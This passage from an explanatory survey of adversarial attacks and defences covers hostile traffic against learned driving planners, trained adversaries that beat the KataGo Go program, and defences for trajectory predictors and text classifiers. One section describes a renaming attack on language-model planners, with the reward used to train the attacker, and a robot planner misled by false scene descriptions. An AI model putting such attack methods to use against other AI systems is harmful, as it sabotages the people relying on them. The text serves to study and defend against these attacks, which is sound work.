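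The isolation of harmful errors offers less protection against a deliberate attack, since an attacker can search for one and use it repeatedly. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, argue that once an attacker has found an effective disturbance, developers can no longer treat it as a rare case. The attacker still has to reproduce the error precisely, which may be possible for someone who can send false data straight to the planner. Placing objects beside the road gives an attacker less control, as the cardboard attack on parked cars showed.

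A fixed set of tests can easily miss such isolated errors. In simulations with altered stop signs, Molina-Markham and colleagues compared a dummy defense that never raises an alarm with one that cross-checks several sensors. The two scored the same on some signs, so a test using only those signs would not have told them apart.

### Learned driving among hostile cars

UniAD and VAD are neural networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. In December 2025, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, reported closed-loop tests of both among cars that try to cause a collision. They used 500 traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings and ran each one twice. In the first run, the other cars repeated their recorded movements while the network drove. Before the second run, a trajectory predictor proposed 32 possible paths for one of the other cars, and the platform chose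 the path with the highest value of

$$p \cdot c^{\,w_c} \cdot e^{-w_j J}$$

p is the probability the predictor assigns to the path, c is larger the sooner the path would hit the network's car if that car drove as it did in the first run, J measures jerkiness, and $w_c$ and $w_j$ are weights. The chosen car might cut in, brake suddenly or cross the network's path at a junction. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

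| Measure | UniAD, normal traffic | UniAD, hostile car | VAD, normal traffic | VAD, hostile car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| Staying on the road | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Share of route completed | 0.905 | 0.679 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Share of scenes completed | 0.867 | 0.398 | 0.806 | 0.408 |
| Overall driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 0.615 | 0.340 |

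The overall score fell by almost half for both networks. They stayed on the road as well as before, so the lower scores come mainly from collisions and unfinished routes.

Because the hostile car was aimed at the network's car, some of the collisions may have been unavoidable even for a good driver. Geng and colleagues did not test a human driver or a rule-based planner in the same scenes, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the networks.

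The camera images were also generated, because the recorded ones no longer matched the scene once the cars had moved differently. Geng and colleagues argue that image quality did not cause the crashes, but in their own check, UniAD's average precision at detecting objects was 18.5% on generated images and 37.9% on real ones. Both runs used generated images, so image quality does not explain the whole drop between them, but it may still have made the hostile car harder to detect.

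### Which failures come from learning

The planners attacked by Vemprala and Kapoor, Szvoren and colleagues, Wan and colleagues, and Sadeghi and colleagues did not learn their decisions from data. Three of the attacks exploit ordinary weaknesses in software or algorithms. Malicious software could change the delayed robot's map, and the vehicle stuck between two boxes had too large a safety margin. The drones' optimisers could get stuck or take too long, as optimisers sometimes do even without an attacker.

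The crashes found by Sadeghi and colleagues look much more like adversarial examples for images. A search found small, precisely chosen errors that had a large effect, while most similar errors did no harm. There was no single line of code to correct. Neither planner was a neural network, so this pattern can arise without learning, but in a real vehicle the errors would probably come from a learned detector.

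Only UniAD, VAD and the two robot-arm systems were learned planners, and their results do not show that learning made them easier to attack. Only the test with boxes around the robot arm compared learned and ordinary planners directly, and both kinds failed to reach the goal. The ordinary planners check every movement for collisions before they return a path, but the learned systems had no such check and sometimes hit the boxes.

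## Attacks on game-playing search and language-model planners

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, uses a neural network to judge positions and a hand-written search to look ahead through possible moves. Attacks on it therefore test how far search can correct the network's misjudgements. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games, at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

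In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

The network has two outputs. The policy gives each possible next move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The value estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo learned both by playing against itself, training the policy to imitate the choices of the full search and the value to predict the winner.

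The search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is a visit, so a setting of 4,096 visits means that KataGo examines about that many positions before it moves. To decide where to look next, it walks down the tree from the current position. At each of its own turns it follows the move c with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

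Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions already examined after move c, and n(c) is the number of those positions. The policy's probability for the move is π(c), N is the total of n(c) over all moves, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search follows the moves that look worst for KataGo.

Suppose that α is 1 and N is 100. Move A has an average value of 0.60 and a probability of 0.5, and the search has examined 70 positions after it, so it scores 0.60 + 0.5 × 10/71 = 0.67. Move B has an average value of 0.55 and a probability of 0.2, but the search has examined only 9 positions after it. It scores 0.55 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.75, so the search examines B next. Once it has used all its visits, KataGo tends to play the move it has examined most.

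Unless the search reaches the end of the game, every number in these averages comes from the value network. If the network evaluates a family of positions incorrectly, averaging more evaluations of them doesn't correct the error. The search has to look far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

### Training an opponent to beat it

The attacker in this case only plays legal moves. There is no original input to alter and no limit on the size of a change. If v is the victim, whose network stays fixed, the attacker looks for the way of playing, a, that beats it most often:

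$$\max_a \; \Pr(a \text{ beats } v)$$

Wang and colleagues contrast this with an attack that is closer to those on images. It adds two stones to the board and makes KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits. They point out that an opponent who could force such moves on KataGo would have much easier ways to win.

The rules of Go determine who has won, so researchers don't need to check whether an attack changed the correct answer, as they do with driving paths and film reviews. But a win could simply mean that the attacker is the better player. To rule this out, a Go novice on the team played the trained adversary and won. The adversary also ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

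The attacker does not need the network's parameters, but must be able to run the network on any position. This is easy with KataGo, since anyone can download it. The training works as follows:

1. Start with a small network of the same type as KataGo's and random parameters.
2. Play against an early, weak version of KataGo that does no search, and learn only from the adversary's own turns.
3. Choose the adversary's moves with a tree search that takes the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy instead of the adversary's own.
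4. When the adversary wins more than half its games, move on to a later version of KataGo.
5. Once the adversary can beat the newest version, raise KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this rule. It lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, and won 99.9% of games against the version without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The team then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still lose it the game, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test. A second round of training against the patched program produced a very different and much more powerful attack.

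### The encircled group

The second adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would easily see the danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often does not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

The table shows the results against KataGo without the patch. The adversary itself used 600 visits per move throughout.

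| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The team estimate that KataGo plays better than any human at about 128 visits or more. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Another group independently attacked a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows, and won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits.

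More search helps KataGo, but an adversary can adapt to it. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. However, the adversary that had trained against more search set longer traps. In the games it won against 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves when an earlier adversary played KataGo with less search. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at a million visits, it did not find the right move even with a billion.

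The expert then learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, then the strongest on the server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each, and other players have since repeated the attack on several more programs. The attack is a general strategy that a person can use in many different games, whereas the crafted driving paths may work only if a car follows them to within centimetres.

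The trained adversary transferred less well to other programs than the attack did when humans played it. Trained only against KataGo, it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo. Even so, the best human players almost never beat either program in normal play.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

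In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which an attack on a ring was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later results of this defence and two others. The second defence had nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it evaluates large rings wrongly. So the team trained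 a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professional players.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" attack, no ring | 512 visits | 91% |
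| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last adversary in the race | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by an adversary from outside the race | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
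| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to recapture one. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids.

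All the other new attacks use rings that differ in size and in the stones inside them. A human player finds these variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle each variant it trained on but did not generalise well to the next. Tseng and colleagues found that during the arms race each improved KataGo soon won more than 95% of games, at 256 visits, against the adversary it had trained against. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited how many variants KataGo could train against.

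The vision transformer result shows that the weakness can occur without convolution. At 512 visits, the new program lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never played against it. The team still suspects self-play, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that neither side would create. This is plausible, but they have not tested a strong Go program trained in another way.

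The defences did make attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the adversary from outside the arms race won only 4% of games, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. Wang and colleagues consider it possible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical. The tests also favour the attacker, who can train for as long as necessary against a defender that does not change.

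### Renaming a planning task

A large language model can also plan by reading a description of the situation, the goal and the permitted actions, then writing a sequence of steps. The names in the description provide hints, since "pick up" often comes before "put down" in ordinary language. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) tested planners with misleading or meaningless names. Their attack, Symbolic-Swapper, renames the actions, the objects and the predicates (the facts that can be true of objects, such as "x is on y"). It leaves the rest of the description unchanged, so every task can still be solved.

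One of their tasks has four blocks, here labelled A to D. At the start, A is on D and B is on C, and the goal is to put D on B while B stays on C. A hand can hold one block at a time. The table gives a correct plan with ordinary names and with the names the attack produced.

| Step | Ordinary names | Names after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack A from D | wetcatsmines ghazalfrogs purgeswimmer |
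| 2 | put down A | erebuspocketed ghazalfrogs |
| 3 | pick up D | aegyptianzubruch purgeswimmer |
| 4 | stack D on B | glowingspork purgeswimmer gonzomango |

The description still fully defines every action. It permits "wetcatsmines x y" only if "fragilebottles x y" (x is on y), "frostyaxe x" (nothing is on x) and "kilovinylord" (the hand is empty) are all true. After the action, these three facts are false, and "ketozh x" (the hand holds x) and "frostyaxe y" are true. A planner that tracks which facts are true does not need the words' meanings.

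The renaming comes from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. Obadinma and Zhu first trained it on 500 sets of names that had already caused many plans to fail. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from a score. In each round it proposes four sets of names, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, tries to solve a task with each set. If m is the number of duplicate, missing or unchanged names, and s is the average similarity in meaning between old and new names on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

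$$r = \begin{cases} 2 + 0.5\,(1-s) - 0.1\,m & \text{if the plan fails} \\ -0.1\,m & \text{if the plan works} \end{cases}$$

Training raises the probability of sets that score above the average of their group of four. Another model reads the failed attempts and writes notes on which names caused problems, and the attacking model sometimes receives one of these notes as a hint.

### How often the plans failed

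The main targets were DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, two models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering. In the Unlock task, an agent on a small grid has to fetch a key and open a door, while in Go To Object it only has to reach a particular object. The table shows the share of correct plans when the model wrote the whole plan in one attempt.

| Model and task | Original names | Random English words | Optimised names |
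|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Unlock | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Go To Object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1, blocks | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, Unlock | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| o4-mini, Go To Object | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| o4-mini, blocks | 92% | 44% | 40% |

On Unlock, the choice of names affected success far more than the loss of meaning alone, at least for DeepSeek-R1. On the blocks task, random words already caused most of the drop in success, and the optimised names were hardly worse for o4-mini. The optimised names also reduced the success of models from other developers, although the attack was trained only against DeepSeek-V3.2. On Unlock, they cut Qwen3-Next's success rate from 59% to 26% and gpt-oss-120b's from 83% to 55%.

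Feedback during the task protected the models in some cases. When they saw the result of each action before choosing the next, optimised names lowered success on Go To Object only from 100% to 92% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for o4-mini. On the harder Unlock task, success still fell from 99% to 53% and 40%, respectively.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked the models to translate the strange names back into ordinary words. On Go To Object, o4-mini recovered the function of 82% of the names, as judged by another language model. When it planned with its own translations, its success rate rose from 60% to 98%. DeepSeek-R1 also recovered most of the names in that task. On the blocks task, the two models recovered only about half of the names, and success rose from 40% to 64% for o4-mini and from 33% to 55% for DeepSeek-R1. The models could therefore often work out what the names meant, but did not fully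 use this ability while planning.

It is less clear what makes a set of names effective. In one failed attempt at a blocks task, many of the names were long strings with shared parts, such as "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically", which are easy to confuse. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included a remark that it may be mistaken about the objects, and it then output a plan that its reasoning had already identified as breaking the rules. Length alone does not explain the effect, since on Go To Object the names that caused most plans to fail averaged 11 characters, while those that caused few failures averaged 16.

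The attack sets no limit on how strange the new names may look, and the team say that avoiding detection was not their main concern. Anyone who read the altered description would notice the change at once. People might also plan badly with such names, but the paper gives no human results for comparison. The test is therefore better evidence that these models depend on familiar words than that an attacker could deceive them unnoticed. An attacker would also need a way to change names in the text the model reads, such as a software tool's documentation. All the tested models date from 2025, so the failure rates may not hold for newer ones.

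### What a symbolic solver does differently

A symbolic solver is a program that searches for a plan by applying the formal rules of the task. It checks whether two symbols are the same, but not what they mean. Let ρ be a renaming that gives every symbol its own new name, and let P be the task. Then

$$(a_1,\dots,a_T)\ \text{solves}\ P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (\rho(a_1),\dots,\rho(a_T))\ \text{solves}\ \rho(P)$$

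Renaming a task doesn't change the search problem for a symbolic solver. At most, the names could affect which of several correct plans the solver finds first, for instance if it tries actions in alphabetical order. Obadinma and Zhu relied on this when they used such a solver to check each renamed task before giving it to the language models.

Adding a solver to a language model does not provide this protection if the model has to write the solver's input. In one tested method, the model turns the task description into a program that finds the plan. With this method, DeepSeek-R1's success on the blocks task fell from 72% to 36% with random words and to 30% with optimised names. Its success on Unlock fell further, from 98% to 3%, but the grid tasks had no solver, only a function for checking finished plans.

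A solver can still produce a useless plan if it receives false facts, as a route planner does when its map contains a false obstacle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, found that false descriptions of a robot's surroundings can also mislead its language-model planner, though the descriptions changed the plan much more often than they led to the outcome the attacker wanted.

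## Which defences carry over from image classification

Researchers have applied four kinds of defence from image classification to trajectory predictors, text classifiers and planners. They train the model on attacked inputs, average its outputs over noisy copies of the input, look for signs of tampering, or try to prove that no allowed change to the input can alter the output.

Each of these defences needs a test by an attacker who knows about it and can search again on the defended system. A perturbation computed for the undefended system may fail only because the system has changed. Even when the attacker searches again, a defence can hide the signal that guides the search without removing the weakness. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found an example when they compared defences for BERT in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. One defence, SAFER, classifies many slightly altered copies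 of a text and combines the results. On news reports, accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% when SAFER averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted their votes.

Replacing one word rarely changes the votes, so TextFooler often finds no replacement that lowers the score and skips the word. An attack that needs only labels would not have this problem, so much of the apparent gain may be an artefact of the test. Li and colleagues recommend averaged scores for comparing defences.

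### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the developer looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation computes the attack, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer minimisation trains the model as usual on the altered inputs. The developer alternates between the two, so the model always trains against attacks on its current version.

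In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that this recipe works poorly on trajectory predictors and developed a modified version called RobustTraj. The table shows AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) in metres for the best of five forecasts. The team trained a separate model for each attack limit, and the "no attack" column shows results for the models trained for the 0.5-metre limit.

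| Training method | No attack | Shifts up to 0.5 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 5.09 | 8.57 |
| Simple adversarial training | 2.52 | 3.81 | 6.81 |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 | 2.73 | 2.86 |

At the 0.5-metre limit, RobustTraj cut error under attack by 46% and raised normal error by about 3%. Simple adversarial training cut error under attack by only 25% and raised normal error by 35%.

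One reason for the difference is that AgentFormer draws random numbers to produce several possible futures. This randomness makes the gradient noisy, so the attacks used in training are weak. RobustTraj instead computes the attacks with the most likely draw.

Adversarial training can also teach a predictor to ignore the past path, because the added noise makes that path unreliable. In an experiment for RobustTraj, a model saw the top left quarter of a handwritten digit and had to draw the rest. After training with adversarial noise, it drew the same digit whatever that quarter showed. RobustTraj therefore also trains on unaltered paths and penalises large changes in the model's internal summary of the past. It adds training paths generated with a vehicle model, which reduce overfitting.

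The team then connected AgentFormer to a planner and attacked a series of forecasts. The ordinary model led to ten collisions, and the RobustTraj model led to none.

However, the attacks could shift each coordinate by up to the limit with no restriction on speed or acceleration. Many of the altered paths may therefore be impossible to drive, and the 46% figure does not measure how much RobustTraj would help against drivable paths.

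The small loss of accuracy on normal driving is not typical either. In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor based on LaneGCN, which models the lanes as a graph. On the Argoverse 1 dataset, standard adversarial training reduced the ADE under attack from 5.17 to 3.79 metres but raised the normal ADE by 17%, from 1.43 to 1.67 metres. Their own method also teaches the model to recognise whether a car is going left, right or straight on, and how closely it follows the car ahead. On Argoverse 2, it reduced the ADE under attack from 4.52 to 2.67 metres but raised the normal ADE by 52%, from 0.79 to 1.20 metres.

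The protection also depends on which attack the developer trains against, and the best choice isn't always the attack the model will face. On Argoverse 1, an attack that maximises ADE caused an error of 4.28 metres after standard training against sideways attacks, 3.76 metres after training against the ADE attack itself, and 3.33 metres after training against attacks along the road.

Adversarial training needs a different inner step for text, because an attacker chooses among real words. The usual solution is to shift each word's embedding in the direction that raises the loss, even if no real word lies there. FreeLB does this but allows only tiny shifts. Li and colleagues removed this limit, took more steps, and called the result FreeLB++. The table compares it with other defences for BERT on IMDB film reviews. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words, with up to 50 candidate replacements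 for each.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adding ready-made attacked reviews to the training data | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| SAFER, averaged scores | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ slightly raised accuracy on unaltered reviews, whereas adversarial training made trajectory predictors less accurate on normal driving. TextFooler still flipped about half of the FreeLB++ model's correct predictions. On news reports under BERT-Attack, RanMASK, which hides random words and averages the results, did better than FreeLB++, with 49.5% accuracy compared with 41.8%. The benchmark dates from 2021 and covers only BERT, so the defences may rank differently on newer classifiers.

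### A planner trained against hostile traffic

Adversarial training of a planner can use the behaviour of other road users as the attack. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, July 2026) describes such a method. The method starts with a planner and a traffic model that both generate movement as a sequence of small standard steps. The traffic model has learned from recorded driving how other road users normally behave.

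In the first stage, the planner stays fixed while the traffic model learns to give selected cars a hostile role. The method picks one main attacker in each scene and adds a second only if it expects the pair to do more harm. To work out how much each car contributed, it replays the scene with that car behaving normally. If U(A) is the planner's score when the set of cars A attacks, car i receives the credit

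$$\Delta_i = U(A \setminus \{i\}) - U(A)$$

Suppose the planner scores 0.3 when two cars attack it, 0.8 when the first behaves normally and 0.4 when the second does. The first car gets credit for the difference of 0.5, and the second for 0.1. A further reward for the cars' combined effect keeps the method from discarding a car that is harmless alone but dangerous alongside another.

In the second stage, the traffic model stays fixed and the planner trains against it. Training gives extra weight to scenes where the planner does much worse than its original version did under the same attack. A crash that neither version could avoid therefore counts for little, unlike in the tests of UniAD and VAD. A penalty for departing too far from the original planner is meant to preserve normal driving.

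Nie and colleagues report competitive closed-loop driving on two benchmarks, in both ordinary and difficult traffic. Their method runs its two stages only once, so the planner trains against a fixed adversary. The hardest test would be a new adversary trained against the finished planner, since adversaries trained this way beat every defended Go program.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's output with the average of its outputs for many noisy copies of the input:

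$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

Here ε is random noise with standard deviation σ, and N is the number of copies. A perturbation that works only in a precise form should lose much of its effect when noise disturbs it in most of the copies. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, although retraining with noise may help.

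*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tests this defence with 20 noisy copies per forecast, using the constrained attack that changes acceleration and steering. One version adds noise to the car's positions, and the other adds it to the acceleration and steering, which makes physically impossible jerks less likely. The table gives the ADE in metres for Trajectron++ on roundabouts. All rows with smoothing except the one marked "strong" use the lowest noise level.

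| Smoothing | No attack | Attack limit 0.25 m | Attack limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Positions, no retraining | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Controls, no retraining | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| Controls, strong noise, no retraining | 0.793 | 10.604 | 10.088 |
| Controls, with retraining | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |

With retraining, smoothing cut the error under the 0.25-metre attack by 90%, to 0.487 metres, but more than tripled the normal error, from 0.116 to 0.376 metres. Judged by average error alone, smoothing would be worthwhile only if more than about one car in 18 were attacking. A developer may still accept the higher normal error, since one five-metre error can be more dangerous than many errors of 30 centimetres. Smoothing with strong noise but no retraining doubled the error under attack.

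On the left-turn data, the best consistent setting for Trajectron++ reduced the error under attack by only 1% to 4%. The lowest level of noise on the controls reduced the other predictor ADAPT's error under attack on the same data by 19% to 52%, depending on the attack limit, and hardly changed its error without an attack. Retraining with this noise made ADAPT slightly worse on roundabouts, although it had helped Trajectron++ a great deal. A developer would have to choose the settings separately for each model and kind of traffic.

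The paper does not state whether the team recomputed the attacks for the smoothed models. One result suggests they may not have. For ADAPT on left turns, the smoothed model's error fell from 1.558 to 1.428 metres when the attack limit doubled from 0.5 to 1 metre. Any path allowed under the lower limit is also allowed under the higher one, so a thorough search on the smoothed model should never find a weaker attack at 1 metre. Either the attacks targeted the unsmoothed model or the search missed more damaging paths.

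An attacker who knows about the smoothing can average the gradient over many noisy copies and attack the average forecast directly. Cao and colleagues used this technique, called expectation over transformation, in their planner test. Until someone tests the smoothed predictors against this attack, the 90% reduction is best read as an upper estimate of the protection.

### Spotting and cleaning altered inputs

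Adversarial paths change acceleration often, so Zhang and colleagues flag any path whose acceleration varies by more than a set threshold. On Apolloscape, this test caught 88% of adversarial paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. If one car in a thousand were attacking, a vehicle that observed 1,000 cars would flag about 270 normal cars and probably the one attacker. Braking or handing over to a human after every alarm would be impractical.

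The team's milder response to an alarm is to smooth the flagged path before it reaches the predictor. Smoothing here replaces each position with a weighted average of neighbouring positions, without adding noise. They also tried smoothing every path, and training on paths with random changes. The percentages in the table are averages over three predictors.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error on normal paths |
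|---|---|---|
| Smoothing every path, no retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only flagged paths, no retraining | −12% | +6% |
| Random changes and smoothing in training | −26% | +11% |

These gains are modest, but the attacker knew about the smoothing and included it in the search. In the false lane change described earlier, the training-time defence reduced the leftward deviation from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. The vehicle then needed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 12, which is still hard braking but possible for an ordinary car.

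When Cao and colleagues tested these defences on AgentFormer, the best of them reduced the error under a 0.5-metre attack by 19%, compared with 46% for RobustTraj. The detector is also weak against attackers who know its threshold, because they can add it to the limits on the path and search for one that stays below it. SA-Attack's paths seem to keep a nearly constant speed, so they might pass the test without this adjustment.

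Word attacks leave a different trace, because they tend to replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this on IMDB reviews. A typical word that the genetic attack replaced occurred about 665 times in the training data. Its replacement occurred about 55 times, even when the team left out replacements that never occurred there at all. Their detector works as follows:

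1. Find every word in the text that is rarer than a set threshold.
2. Replace it with the most common word of similar meaning, if that word is more common.
3. Classify the new text.
4. Flag the original if the classifier's confidence in its first label has fallen by more than a second threshold.

In one example, a film review praised "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". The PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the classifier labelled the review negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector changed both words back, and the classifier's confidence in "positive" returned to 99.9%.

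On IMDB, the detector caught 76.4% of successful PWWS attacks and 81.5% of successful genetic attacks on RoBERTa, while flagging 9.3% of unaltered reviews. It was weaker on the short sentences of SST-2, where it caught 65.6% of successful PWWS attacks and 57.0% of successful genetic attacks, and flagged 11.4% of unaltered sentences. Cleaning the texts before classifying them raised accuracy under PWWS on IMDB from 41.0% to 75.4%. On unaltered texts, cleaning lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

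An attacker can try to evade the detector by using only replacements that are as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made the attacks much less effective, because few candidate words remained. They do not settle whether the detector would catch the attacks that still succeed. If the result holds up, the detector would be useful even against an attacker who knows about it, because trying to evade it would make the attacks less effective.

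### Guarantees for word substitutions

A certified defence tries to prove that no text in the allowed set changes the label. A failed attack cannot prove this. Testing every text is impossible. If each word of a 100-word review can stay or take one of eight replacements, there are $9^{100}$ versions, a number with 96 digits.

Interval bound propagation checks all combinations of word replacements at once by calculating with ranges. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value in each embedding dimension across the possible replacements. It then works out, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on the classifier's scores. If the correct label's lower limit is above every other label's upper limit, no combination of replacements can change the answer. The ranges usually widen at each layer and include combinations of values that no real text produces, so the method often fails to certify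 texts that are safe.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how sensitive the classifier is to each input number. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input j, a number at least as large as the steepest slope of that output with respect to that input. If $\delta_j$ is the change in input j, the output $F_i$ cannot move further than

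$$\big|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)\big| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Suppose a score above zero means "positive" and a review scores 0.8. One input number can change by at most 0.2 and has a growth bound of 1.5. Another can change by at most 0.4 and has a growth bound of 0.5. The score can fall by at most 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, to 0.3, so no allowed replacement can change the label.

During training, the method adds the sum of the entries of M to the loss, which pushes the classifier towards smaller slopes. The table shows the accuracy of a recurrent classifier on IMDB. PSO stands for the SememePSO attack.

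| Training | No attack | PWWS | Genetic attack | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Growth bounds | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |

Training with growth bounds kept the full accuracy on unaltered reviews, whereas training with interval bounds lowered it by 11.5 percentage points. Growth-bound training was also more than 11 times faster. But the robustness figures are accuracies measured under particular attacks, not guarantees. Bouri and Saoud call the 84.3% "certified robust accuracy", yet it is the same figure as the accuracy measured under PSO. PWWS lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 76.8%, so 84.3% cannot be a guaranteed minimum for any set of replacements that includes those of PWWS.

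Small slopes prove nothing about a given review unless the bound has been checked and is smaller than the gap between the scores. The published formulas for M describe a single recurrent cell or a convolutional layer, but a guarantee for the label must also cover the rest of the classifier.

A complete proof applies only to the stated set of word substitutions. In this study, the set contains a word's eight nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in the embedding space, whereas TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates. The choice of synonym list also affects defences without proofs, and a real defender does not know which list the attacker will use. Li and colleagues tested three defences that rely on such a list. The defences' accuracy under TextFooler on news reports was 11 to 16 percentage points lower when they used a different list from the attacker's than when they used the same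 one.

The growth bound method also does not cover attacks that add or delete words, so its guarantee excludes a trigger phrase at the start of a review and a completely rewritten message. A larger set of neighbours would cover more attacks, but it might include opposites, such as "bad" for "good". A classifier with a guarantee for that set would have to give both versions of the review the same label, which would be wrong for one of them.

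## Attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and weather forecasts

Spammers were altering messages to get past learned filters years before researchers fooled a deep image classifier. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that spammers were adding harmless words and using fewer suspicious ones. The tricks weren't working yet, and his filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam.

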